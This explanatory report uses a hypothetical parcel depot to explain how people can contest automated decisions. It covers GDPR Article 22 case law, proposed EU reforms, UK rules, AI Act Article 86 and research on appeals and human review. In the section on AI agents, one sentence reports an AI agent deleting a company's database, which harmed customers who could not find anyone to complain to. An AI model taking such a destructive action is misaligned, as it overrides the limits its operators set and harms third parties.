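Adults read roughly four words a second, and a passing van is in view for about two seconds, so people can read about eight words. A code would be pointless because people wouldn't have time to scan it. The managers could use seven words: "Filming street. No face recognition. Van 27." The notice doesn't need the depot's name, which is already on the van.

The fuller notice would go to every household on the routes, to the local council and onto the depot's website, with a recorded version on the phone line.

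| Line of the notice | What it lets a passer-by do |
|---|---|
| "Our vans film the road and pavement while they drive." | Work out whether a van may have filmed them, or turn away if they see one in time |
| "We use the film only to settle claims about crashes and deliveries. We do not use face recognition." | Object, with evidence, if the depot uses the film for anything else |
| "We delete film after 14 days. We keep film of every crash until any claim is settled." | Ask before the deadline; someone in hospital doesn't lose the evidence |
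| "To see film of yourself, ask us to delete it, or have your house blurred, call us with the street, the time and, if you can, the van number. We will reply within five working days." | Make a request that the depot can actually find and answer |
| "If we refuse, you can complain to the data protection authority." | Go to someone independent of the depot |
| "The council will review with us in March whether our vans need cameras. Send it your views by 1 February." | Challenge the filming itself |

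The first line is the weakest, because few people can avoid a van they have only just seen. The last line is the only one that helps someone who objects to the filming itself, and it is worth printing only if the managers are willing to remove the cameras.

Although the law doesn't require it, the managers should send residents of the busiest streets a separate page about the routes. It could give the number of vans a day, why the program routes so many down their street, and the date when a residents' panel will next discuss it. Before printing any of this, the managers could ask a friend who has never worked at the depot to walk past a van, call the phone number and try to get the footage.

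## Testing a case against GDPR Article 22

A picker who wants to contest a warning will probably come across Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's best-known rule on decisions by software. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article applies only if a case passes four tests, and the cases of most people on the depot managers' list fail one of the first two.

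### The tests in order

1. Is there personal data? This means information about someone who is identified or whom somebody could identify. A worker number is enough, even without a name.
2. Is there a decision about that person? A general rule that applies to everyone is not a decision about any of them, and neither is a stored record.
3. Did the deployer reach the decision solely by automated means, without meaningful human involvement? The technology doesn't matter. A ten-minute threshold that a manager typed into a settings page counts as much as a trained model.
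4. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects? Dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. As examples of similar effects, a recital to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human involvement. European regulators' guidelines also ask how long an effect lasts and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person.

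If the answer to all four questions is yes, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

The last step is to check the safeguards. A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set out its own safeguards.

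Because of this order, someone whose case fails the third test gets none of Article 22's three safeguards. If a human took a meaningful part in the decision, the article gives the affected person no right to have another human review it, however bad the first human's judgement was.

### How courts have read the tests

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions. A bank that buys a score usually can't explain it, so she had nobody to ask. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in case C-634/21. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end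 a contract.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person never objected. It didn't say how heavily a decision must rely on a score for the prohibition to apply. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 surely draws strongly on it, but national courts will have to decide whether the same is true of a bank that follows it in 80.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review was enough to stop a decision from being solely automated. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how software had assigned them work, scored them for possible fraud and, in some cases, removed them from the platform. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud cases. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it held that the decisions were solely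 automated. It also found that some of the systems that allocate rides and set fares made automated decisions with significant effects, since drivers' incomes depend on them.

A third ruling covers what a person can learn after an automated decision. An Austrian woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. In case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula or the algorithm itself would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. At the depot, such an explanation could be as simple as "You had three gaps of more than ten minutes on Tuesday, and two would not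 have led to a warning."

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more because of trade secrets. The court held that a company making that claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The worker may still not see everything, but the depot can't end the discussion by saying its supplier's formula is confidential.

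The largest penalty under Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these were solely automated decisions because no human took part, and that they were significant, even when temporary, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from rides.

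The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is still less than half the maximum. Uber has stopped the automated suspensions and appealed. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, confirms that no court has yet given a final decision.

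The fine is a strong warning to deployers, but it came six years after the 2020 French complaint that led to it. The money goes to the state, so a driver who wants compensation has to claim it separately.

### Four cases at the depot

In the first of four hypothetical cases, the depot's software automatically ends a worker's contract after a third warning. In the second, the software proposes a warning and a supervisor approves it within seconds. In the third, a van films a passer-by. In the fourth, a resident lives on Mill Lane, where the routing program sends vans all day.

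| Case | Personal data? | Decision about the person? | Solely automated? | Legal or significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic dismissal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning approved in seconds | Yes | Yes | Probably | Depends on what follows from a warning |
| Passer-by on film | Yes, if recognisable | No: drops out here | | |
| Vans on Mill Lane | No, for most residents: drops out here | | | |

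The automatic dismissal passes all four tests, so the managers need an exception, and one will be hard to find. Consent from employees carries little weight. Assuming no national law authorises dismissal by software, only the exception for decisions necessary for a contract remains. Under regulators' guidelines, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. The depot issues 1,000 warnings a year, or about four per working day, and only a few of those would be a worker's third, so a manager could read each day's files in a morning. It is also doubtful whether ending a contract can be necessary for performing it.

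The dismissal is therefore unlawful, and an appeals process would not make it lawful. Article 22 requires safeguards in addition to an exception, so they can't replace one. Managers sometimes wrongly assume that they may automate anything as long as people can complain afterwards.

The supervisor's case is harder to decide. Suppose the supervisor approves the day's four proposed warnings on a screen in 12 seconds. Nobody can check a scanner log in three seconds, and the Amsterdam judgment suggests that a court would ignore this kind of approval. *SCHUFA* supports the same conclusion, although it concerned two separate companies, whereas the depot's software and supervisor are part of the same company. Under the regulators' guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the supervisor spent ten minutes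 on each warning, or about 40 minutes a day, and sometimes cancelled one, the case would fail the third test and fall outside Article 22.

Even with the 12-second supervisor, the worker could lose at the fourth test, because a warning that stays in a file for six months and then expires may not affect anyone significantly. A warning that costs a bonus or brings dismissal one step closer is more likely to meet the test, because the court in *SCHUFA* considered what the bank did with the score as well as the score itself. Nobody can be sure how a court would treat a first warning. A careful deployer would assume that it counts, because otherwise it could face a dispute over all the warnings after the third.

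The passer-by is recognisable on film, so the depot is processing personal data. But the van only records, and the depot deletes the film after 14 days without deciding anything about the people in it. If an employee later watches the film to settle a claim about a crash, the employee makes the decision, so the case fails the third test instead. The passer-by has other rights under the GDPR, including the right to ask for a copy of the film and to object to the filming. A shop door that refused to open for a face on a watchlist would be different, because the shop would be deciding automatically to exclude someone. Police forces have their own EU directive, with a separate rule on automated decisions.

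Most Mill Lane residents' cases fail the first test, because the routing program has no data about residents who haven't ordered anything. A resident waiting for a parcel does appear in the data, as an address. That resident's case fails the second test, because the program decides how a van will get to its next stop and makes no decision about the resident.

The van's driver has a stronger claim over the route than anyone who lives along it. The program tracks and directs the driver, somewhat like the systems in the Uber and Ola cases. A driver on a fixed wage would probably still fail the fourth test, but one paid per delivery might not.

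### Effects that no one person can claim

The residents failed because of the scope of Article 22 rather than careless drafting. The article is part of a law about personal data, and each of its tests applies to one person at a time, which excludes several common kinds of harm.

A change can affect a whole group without being a decision about any one person. Suppose the managers cut the idle threshold from ten minutes to eight. All 400 workers have to hurry, but the software has not yet made a decision about any of them. Someone who later gets a warning for a nine-minute gap can contest the warning but not the threshold, because the threshold was never a decision about that worker.

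Harm can also come from what a system infers from other people's data. Suppose the software finds that workers who commute for more than an hour slow down late in a shift, and the depot starts to mark down job applicants who live far away. An applicant whom it rejects automatically may well have a case, and could demand an explanation under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. The applicant can also correct a wrong address, but has no right to inspect the records of the 400 workers the pattern came from, or to show that they slowed down for some other reason, such as an early start. Those workers can't object on the applicant's behalf either, because the decision wasn't about them.

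Noise and fumes would be hard to challenge even if the law dropped its first two tests, because the fourth test considers the effect on each person separately. All 2,000 residents of the busiest streets could lose a little sleep, and every claim could still fail because the effect on each resident was not significant.

The GDPR lets people pool their claims to some extent by allowing an association to complain on their behalf. The Uber case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took up complaints from 171 drivers. This helps people who have no lawyer and fear their employer. But unlike those drivers, residents who appear in no data have no individual claims to pool. They have to rely on traffic, planning and environmental law, which doesn't require them to appear in a database.

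### The proposal to recast Article 22

The 2016 wording of Article 22 is still in force in December 2026, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The new text would begin by stating when a significant decision may be based solely on automated processing, rather than with a person's right, but the three permitted situations would stay the same. It would also allow a deployer to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

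The first of these changes may matter less than it seems to. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. But a rule that permits something only in three situations forbids it in all others, and the court in *SCHUFA* already reads the present text as a prohibition. The loss would be partly one of emphasis, since people may find it easier to rely on a sentence that gives them a right than on one that gives companies a conditional permission.

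The change to the contract exception has more substance, and businesses have a fair point about it. If automation counted as unnecessary whenever a human could make the decision, almost nobody could use the exception, because even a lender that gets 10,000 applications a week could hire more people to read them. Lawmakers presumably meant the exception to be usable. Companies also say they can't plan around a test that regulators interpret differently.

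EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that automation would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention as a formality. This is most plausible for hiring, because a decision to reject a job applicant concerns "entering into" a contract. Under the proposal, an employer who rejected applicants by software could no longer lose a case just because a recruiter might have read the applications. The employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary in some other sense, but the proposal doesn't make clear what "necessary" would then mean. Lawmakers could meet both sides' concerns by stating what necessity requires, for example that the number of cases makes human decisions impractical. The depot's four warnings a day would fail that test and the lender's 10,000 applications would probably pass.

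The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, disliked the change of structure. An early Council text dropped the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council presidency explained in the Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026) that its compromise kept Article 22 as a right and a prohibition with limited exemptions.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the draft of 22 June, restores the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions and keeps all three safeguards, but it moves towards the Commission's position on the contract exception. Its recital 38 explains that a deployer may automate a decision under that exception even if a human could also take it. The deployer should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods, but this requirement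 compares only automated methods. The draft therefore keeps the structure that civil society groups argued for, while giving businesses much of what they wanted on the contract exception, which would change more cases.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-market critique, criticizes the Council for shortening the law and lengthening its recitals, which leaves more for regulators to interpret. If the point about human alternatives ends up only in a recital, the same criticism will apply to Article 22. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital can't override it.

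The governments were supposed to settle their position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the Council agreed its mandate only on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports late changes on trade secrets and small companies. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), attacks an article that would let companies use personal data for AI with few limits. Neither the late changes nor that article deals with automated decisions, so the June treatment of Article 22 has probably survived, but anyone who needs the exact wording should quote the October document, number 14756/26.

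The first test could also have changed, because the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. This would have let some deployers argue that a coded record wasn't personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states decided to keep the existing definition.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. A draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations can start only after Parliament votes. A deployer who designs a system now should follow the current text, because the final version could still be stricter than the Commission or the Council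 would like.

### What Britain did instead

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced them, and they took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and they require deployers to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

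EU and UK law differ mainly in what happens after a case passes the four tests. In the EU the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK a deployer may usually rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided that the safeguards are in place. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Something like the old prohibition still applies to decisions based on sensitive data.

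If the depot were in Kent, its automatic dismissals would therefore not break data protection law simply because software made them. Employment law would still apply, and a tribunal might look unfavourably on an employer who couldn't say why it had sacked someone. Supporters of the British approach can reasonably say that it lets harmless automation proceed and concentrates on correcting mistakes. Its weakness is that the review comes after the dismissal, so a worker who wins after three weeks has gone three weeks without wages. The approach also depends on reviews that actually correct errors.

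### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fail the third test. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision affects them significantly and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human gave the decision real consideration. A worker whose supervisor spent ten minutes on a serious warning would have no claim under Article 22, but could ask under Article 86 what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were.

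Article 86 is narrower in other respects. It gives people a right to an explanation, but not to contest the decision or have a human reconsider it. It covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as worker monitoring, and excludes those listed under critical infrastructure. It also applies only to AI. If the depot's warnings came from a fixed ten-minute rule written by a manager, the software might not meet the Act's definition of AI, although it would still count as automated processing under the GDPR. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does after *Dun & Bradstreet*.

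Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not help the residents of Mill Lane. A person can use it even if no personal data about them is involved, but they must be subject to a decision, and residents are not subject to one just because their street is full of vans.

The dates have also moved. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, until lawmakers amended it that summer. The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The timetable is now:

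| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including the monitoring of workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since August 2026 because it is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed. But that chapter contains the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. A worker who asks for an explanation now should therefore cite the GDPR as well.

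Some workers may wait much longer, because the Act exempts most private operators of high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. If the depot is still running the same scoring software in December 2027, its workers may get no explanation under Article 86 until the managers replace or substantially redesign it. Until then, a worker whose supervisor properly reviewed a warning can ask for the scan records under the GDPR's ordinary right of access, but has no specific right to learn how the software used them.

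## Setting up a way to challenge decisions and checking that it works

A depot worker whose warning falls outside Article 22 can still contest it if the managers provide a way to do so. The managers have to decide who may complain and about what, who reviews the complaint and by when, and what the reviewer can change. A bad choice on any of these can make the process useless, and the managers may not notice, because an unusable process gets very few complaints.

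### Designing the process

Governments have long dealt with challenges to their decisions. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) turns the main features of Australian administrative law into questions for anyone designing appeals against algorithmic decisions.

Australian law requires standing, which usually means that people can challenge only a decision that affects them. At the depot, the person with standing would be the worker who got the warning. But a worker on a temporary contract may be afraid to complain, so a colleague or union official should be able to do it for them. Groups also need a way to challenge decisions. If 40 pickers get warnings in aisle 9, where the scanners keep losing their connection, a reviewer who reads the files one at a time may conclude that all 40 are slow. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) suggests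 publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. The depot could publish appeals without names.

In Australia, a tribunal reviewing the merits of a decision considers whether it was right given the facts, the law and the policy, while a court considers only whether the official made it lawfully. Checking only whether the rules were followed is a poor way to review decisions made by software, because software usually follows its own rules. If a warehouse picker gets an automated warning for stopping ten minutes to help an injured colleague, a reviewer who may check only whether the scanner recorded a ten-minute gap will have to uphold the warning.

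Lyons and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm that reviewed its own decision would repeat it. A supervisor who sees only the software's summary might also repeat the decision. Alfrink and colleagues say a reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the system supplied.

The depot deletes van film after 14 days. This protects privacy, but a passer-by who complains on day 20 has no film to show a reviewer. The managers can reduce this problem by saving the relevant film as soon as someone complains.

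A workable set of rules for the depot might look like this.

| Complaint | Who may bring it | Who decides | Answer due | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My warning is wrong" | The worker, or someone acting for them | A manager from another site, with the full scanner log | Ten working days, during which the warning has no effect | The warning and any lost bonus |
| "Ten minutes is too strict" | Any worker or group of workers | The depot's managers together with elected worker representatives | One month | The threshold, and past warnings that relied on it |
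| "Software shouldn't score us" | Any worker or group of workers | The company's directors, after a hearing with worker representatives | Three months | Whether the scoring continues |
| "Too many vans use Mill Lane" | Any resident | The residents' panel and the managers | The panel's next meeting | The routes |

An appeals process is only part of what Alfrink and colleagues mean by contestable AI. From a review of the literature, they drew up a framework with five features that a system should have:

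- built-in safeguards, such as a second program that sends doubtful decisions to a person
- controls that let staff correct or override the software
- explanations of decisions, including why the deployer considers them justified
- a way to request human review
- documents and tools that let outsiders examine the whole system

The framework also recommends six practices for the organisation: anticipating harm before building anything, letting affected people argue over the design, testing the system before launch, monitoring it afterwards, training the people who deal with it, and accepting oversight from outside bodies. Most of the papers behind the framework were theoretical, so it is a good checklist but weak evidence that any one practice helps.

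### Amsterdam's camera cars

Amsterdam has a fairly good way to challenge one kind of AI decision. Cars with cameras read the number plates of parked vehicles and check them against a national parking register. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photographs to see whether the software misread the plate or the driver was, for example, unloading. In doubtful cases, a colleague goes to check in person. Anyone who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photographs, with bystanders blurred. A separate service will object on their behalf for free.

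This works because a parking fine is a single decision, the photographs contain most of the evidence, and someone has the power to cancel it. Like the residents of Mill Lane, a person who objects to cars photographing the street has no decision to appeal.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explores a broader kind of challenge through a two-minute video about an imaginary car that looks for rubbish. In the video, people feel watched and avoid the street, the software mistakes people's belongings for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date, so rubbish piles up where no truck comes. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, talk to an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the car, discards personal data, has a person check the images and retrains the model.

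The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and identified 13 challenges from the interviews. The most awkward, which the officials called reporting inequality, is that affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. The city's real pilot of rubbish detection was partly meant to correct this, but changing the system whenever someone complained could bring the inequality back.

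The depot could easily make the same mistake. If the managers move vans away from whichever street sends the most letters, the vans will end up on the street where people have the least time to write. The managers should therefore compare the number of complaints from each street with its traffic, and ask residents of streets with heavy traffic but few complaints why they haven't complained.

The officials said complaints usually reach the city but often get no further. A parking complaint may go from the district office to the parking department and then to a community officer. Suppliers' contracts typically last three years, and the city sometimes can't demand changes until the next one. When a new council changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that carries out the old one. The depot's managers can avoid some of these problems by requiring their supplier to change the idle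 threshold on request.

Alfrink and colleagues conclude that a public system needs five routes for correction. Citizens should be able to challenge individual decisions, the development of the software, and the policy behind it. The city should also study all the appeals together and use what it learns to correct the software and the policy. Amsterdam put most of its effort into individual appeals and participation in development. The study records only officials' opinions of a fictional system, so it can't show whether residents would use these routes.

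### What people want when they complain

Amsterdam also planned software to score addresses that neighbours or rental platforms had reported as illegal holiday lets, so that inspectors could decide which to investigate first. The pandemic delayed the project, and the city had not deployed the software by January 2024. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, used the planned software as a scenario in interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes in six countries. Seven knew little about AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot.

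Each person received a realistic letter warning that their home was an illegal holiday let and that they could be fined up to €21,750. They had six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet about the software, with a list of what had raised their score, such as "Street code +3.87".

Everyone wanted to know why the system had picked them out, including which rule they had supposedly broken and what evidence the city had. They could not learn this from the list of numbers. A depot worker would have the same trouble with a list of weights, but could check a list of times and aisles against what happened that day.

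Most participants who knew little about AI didn't want details of how the model worked, because they couldn't see how to use them in a complaint, but those with experience of fairness in AI wanted them. Some participants questioned the system itself only when they imagined being wrongly flagged for renting out the property, which would be hard to disprove. They thought challenging the whole system would be more feasible if people who had received the letter acted together. Like a public register, technical documents can therefore help people who never read them, if a union or an expert reads them.

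Participants generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen to them, and many also wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. They thought it unfair to have to correct the city's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One participant suggested that officials discuss the case with the person before sending a warning. This would be easy at the depot, which issues about four warnings a day. A supervisor who asked "What happened at 10:40?" would learn about the injured colleague before anyone had to appeal.

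The participants responded to an imaginary letter, and nine of them had a background in computer science or engineering. They also had less to fear from their city than many workers do from their employer.

People may prefer human reviewers partly because they think they can persuade them. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposed this explanation and reported an online study in which people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that human reviewers are more accurate.

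An appeal doesn't always make a decision seem fairer. In an online experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several kinds of appeal against the removal of social media content with no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, people objected to the particular decision but also to inconsistent moderation and the use of automation, neither of which a reviewer of one post can change.

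Later evidence is more encouraging. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) cites a 2023 user study by Yurrita and colleagues in which 267 people judged loan decisions. They found the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the result, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The different settings may explain some of the disagreement, since a rejected borrower mainly wants one decision reversed, while someone who posts every day remains subject to the moderation system. Neither experiment measured whether appeals corrected more errors.

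### How well human reviewers correct errors

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty software look safer than it is, which helps governments justify using it. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

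Newer research supports much of this criticism. In two experiments published by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in 2024, participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. When its advice was wrong, their accuracy fell, particularly if they saw the advice before making their own judgement. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions, and they were as likely to follow the advice of a discriminatory AI system as that of a fair one. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks where people created content.

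The supervisor who approves four warnings in 12 seconds is in much the same position as the people who made decisions with AI advice in these experiments. Someone reviewing a complaint also hears from the worker, who may know about a broken scanner, so they may correct more errors than the people in the experiments did. The depot's managers shouldn't assume this, though. As Alfrink and colleagues point out, human intervention can be biased and make outcomes worse, so a deployer should compare reviewed decisions with fully automated ones.

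The Agudo experiments suggest an easy improvement: a reviewer could read the worker's account and the scanner log, then write down a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a related approach to admissions at Virginia Tech, which pairs human essay readers with an AI scoring system and sends an essay for extra review when the two disagree. This misses errors when the reader and the system make the same mistake, because their agreement means the essay isn't sent for extra review.

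It also has to be clear what counts as an error. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes that many decisions of this kind have no agreed correct answer. A reviewer at the depot can find out whether a scanner lost its connection, but has to judge whether ten minutes was a reasonable time to spend with an injured colleague. The managers and worker representatives should therefore agree on some examples before anyone calculates an error rate.

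### Complaints about AI agents

Complaining about an AI agent can be even harder, because the person harmed may not know an agent was involved. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, people arriving to collect rental cars could complain only to the person at the desk.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents and their governance, including 46 research papers, and recorded whether a reader could clearly see how each of several functions worked.

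| Function | Documents in which it was clear |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one document, Alfrink and colleagues' general design framework, included a clear way to challenge an action, and it doesn't describe an agent. Another 28 covered contestability partially, for example by mentioning feedback without describing who would review it.

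Shi and DiFranzo warn that their figures measure what is publicly visible and don't show how common or effective undisclosed controls are. A research paper about a web-browsing agent is unlikely to describe a complaints desk, even if the company that uses the agent has a good one. They also chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of taking a representative sample, and a single researcher did the main coding. The table therefore doesn't show that only one agent in 63 is contestable.

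Still, secrecy weakens some controls more than others. A pause can stop an agent from deleting a database even if the pause is never disclosed, but a stranger can't use a complaints route without knowing it exists.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote without seeing the agent's full records. If one traveller's agent cancels a booking for two people, the airline could send the other traveller a reference number, the name of the company responsible, and a way to get the booking restored. If the seat might be gone by the time anyone complains, the agent should have to get approval before it cancels. Sharing full records can expose workers' and customers' private information and still leave the affected person with no one to ask for a remedy.

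### When the deployer resists

Many challenges happen outside the processes deployers design. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases through news reports, court documents and official statements. The challengers included affected individuals, campaign groups, workers' organisations and sometimes regulators. They challenged individual outputs, but also a system's design, its use in a particular setting, the institution's practices, and the infrastructure behind it, such as data centres.

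The researchers identified six ways in which institutions responded.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that its clients made the hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people got more hours of home care, although an algorithm had cut them for nearly half |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
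| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then the UK prime minister, called the 2020 A-level grading system "robust" |
| Keep the details secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or concede late | Amazon continued a contested practice while it appealed against a fine |

Some of these responses may sometimes be justified. A supplier may have had no part in a decision, and a police officer may have misused a reliable match. But courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's arguments, and the UK government withdrew the A-level grades.

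Pi and colleagues found that challengers did better when they could trace a definite harm to a particular institution, had allies and publicity, could go to a body with the power to enforce a ruling, and presented their case as part of a wider problem. It also helped if the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. In the A-level case, the harm was immediate and the government could use teachers' assessments instead, so it gave way within the year. European regulators fined Clearview over well-documented violations, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no base in Europe.

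Challenging a formula can take many years. In Idaho, the state blocked scrutiny of its formula by claiming it was secret, so the people whose care it had cut argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system, but the state still hadn't fully carried it out in 2026, about 14 years after the dispute began. Teachers in Houston made a similar argument against a secret formula that had contributed to some of them losing their jobs, and they also won a favourable settlement. People who can't inspect a formula may therefore do better to argue that the secrecy itself prevents a fair hearing.

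The 43 cases can't provide a success rate, because Pi and colleagues chose them for variety and relied on public sources, where complaints that managers quietly settled or threw away would not appear. The cases do suggest that winning a change and getting it carried out are separate tasks. If the depot's managers agree to raise the idle threshold, they should publish the date the software will change, and workers should check then that it has.

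### How many errors go uncorrected

Even a good appeals process corrects only the mistakes that people challenge. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, and Lyons and colleagues report that 230 of them had appealed a decision while 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal, and others didn't expect a reply.

In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older and disabled Americans use, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 81.7% of the ones appealed. Appeals therefore reversed about 9.6% of all refusals, or some 306,000. The figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from others.

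The 82% success rate of appeals doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because their doctor sends in a missing document. The true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from below 10%, if every unchallenged refusal was correct, to around 80%, if unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the others. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth has the same problem, since its claim that an algorithm had a 90% error rate is based on how often appeals succeeded. Pi and colleagues report that UnitedHealth describes the tool as only advisory and tried to limit what the plaintiffs could learn about it. To estimate the true error rate, someone independent would have to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

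The depot's figures show at which stages errors go uncorrected. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 warnings a year are wrong, twice as many as in the earlier example. The depot tells 60 of the 100 affected workers that software proposed the warning and how they can challenge it. A quarter of the 60 complain, and reviewers correct 80% of those 15 warnings. The process therefore corrects 12 errors and leaves 88 uncorrected.

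The managers could try to improve any of these steps.

| Change | Wrong warnings corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Reviewers never miss an error | 15 |
| Tell all 100 workers | 20 |
| Half of the 60 complain instead of a quarter | 24 |
| Review every warning without waiting for a complaint | 80 |

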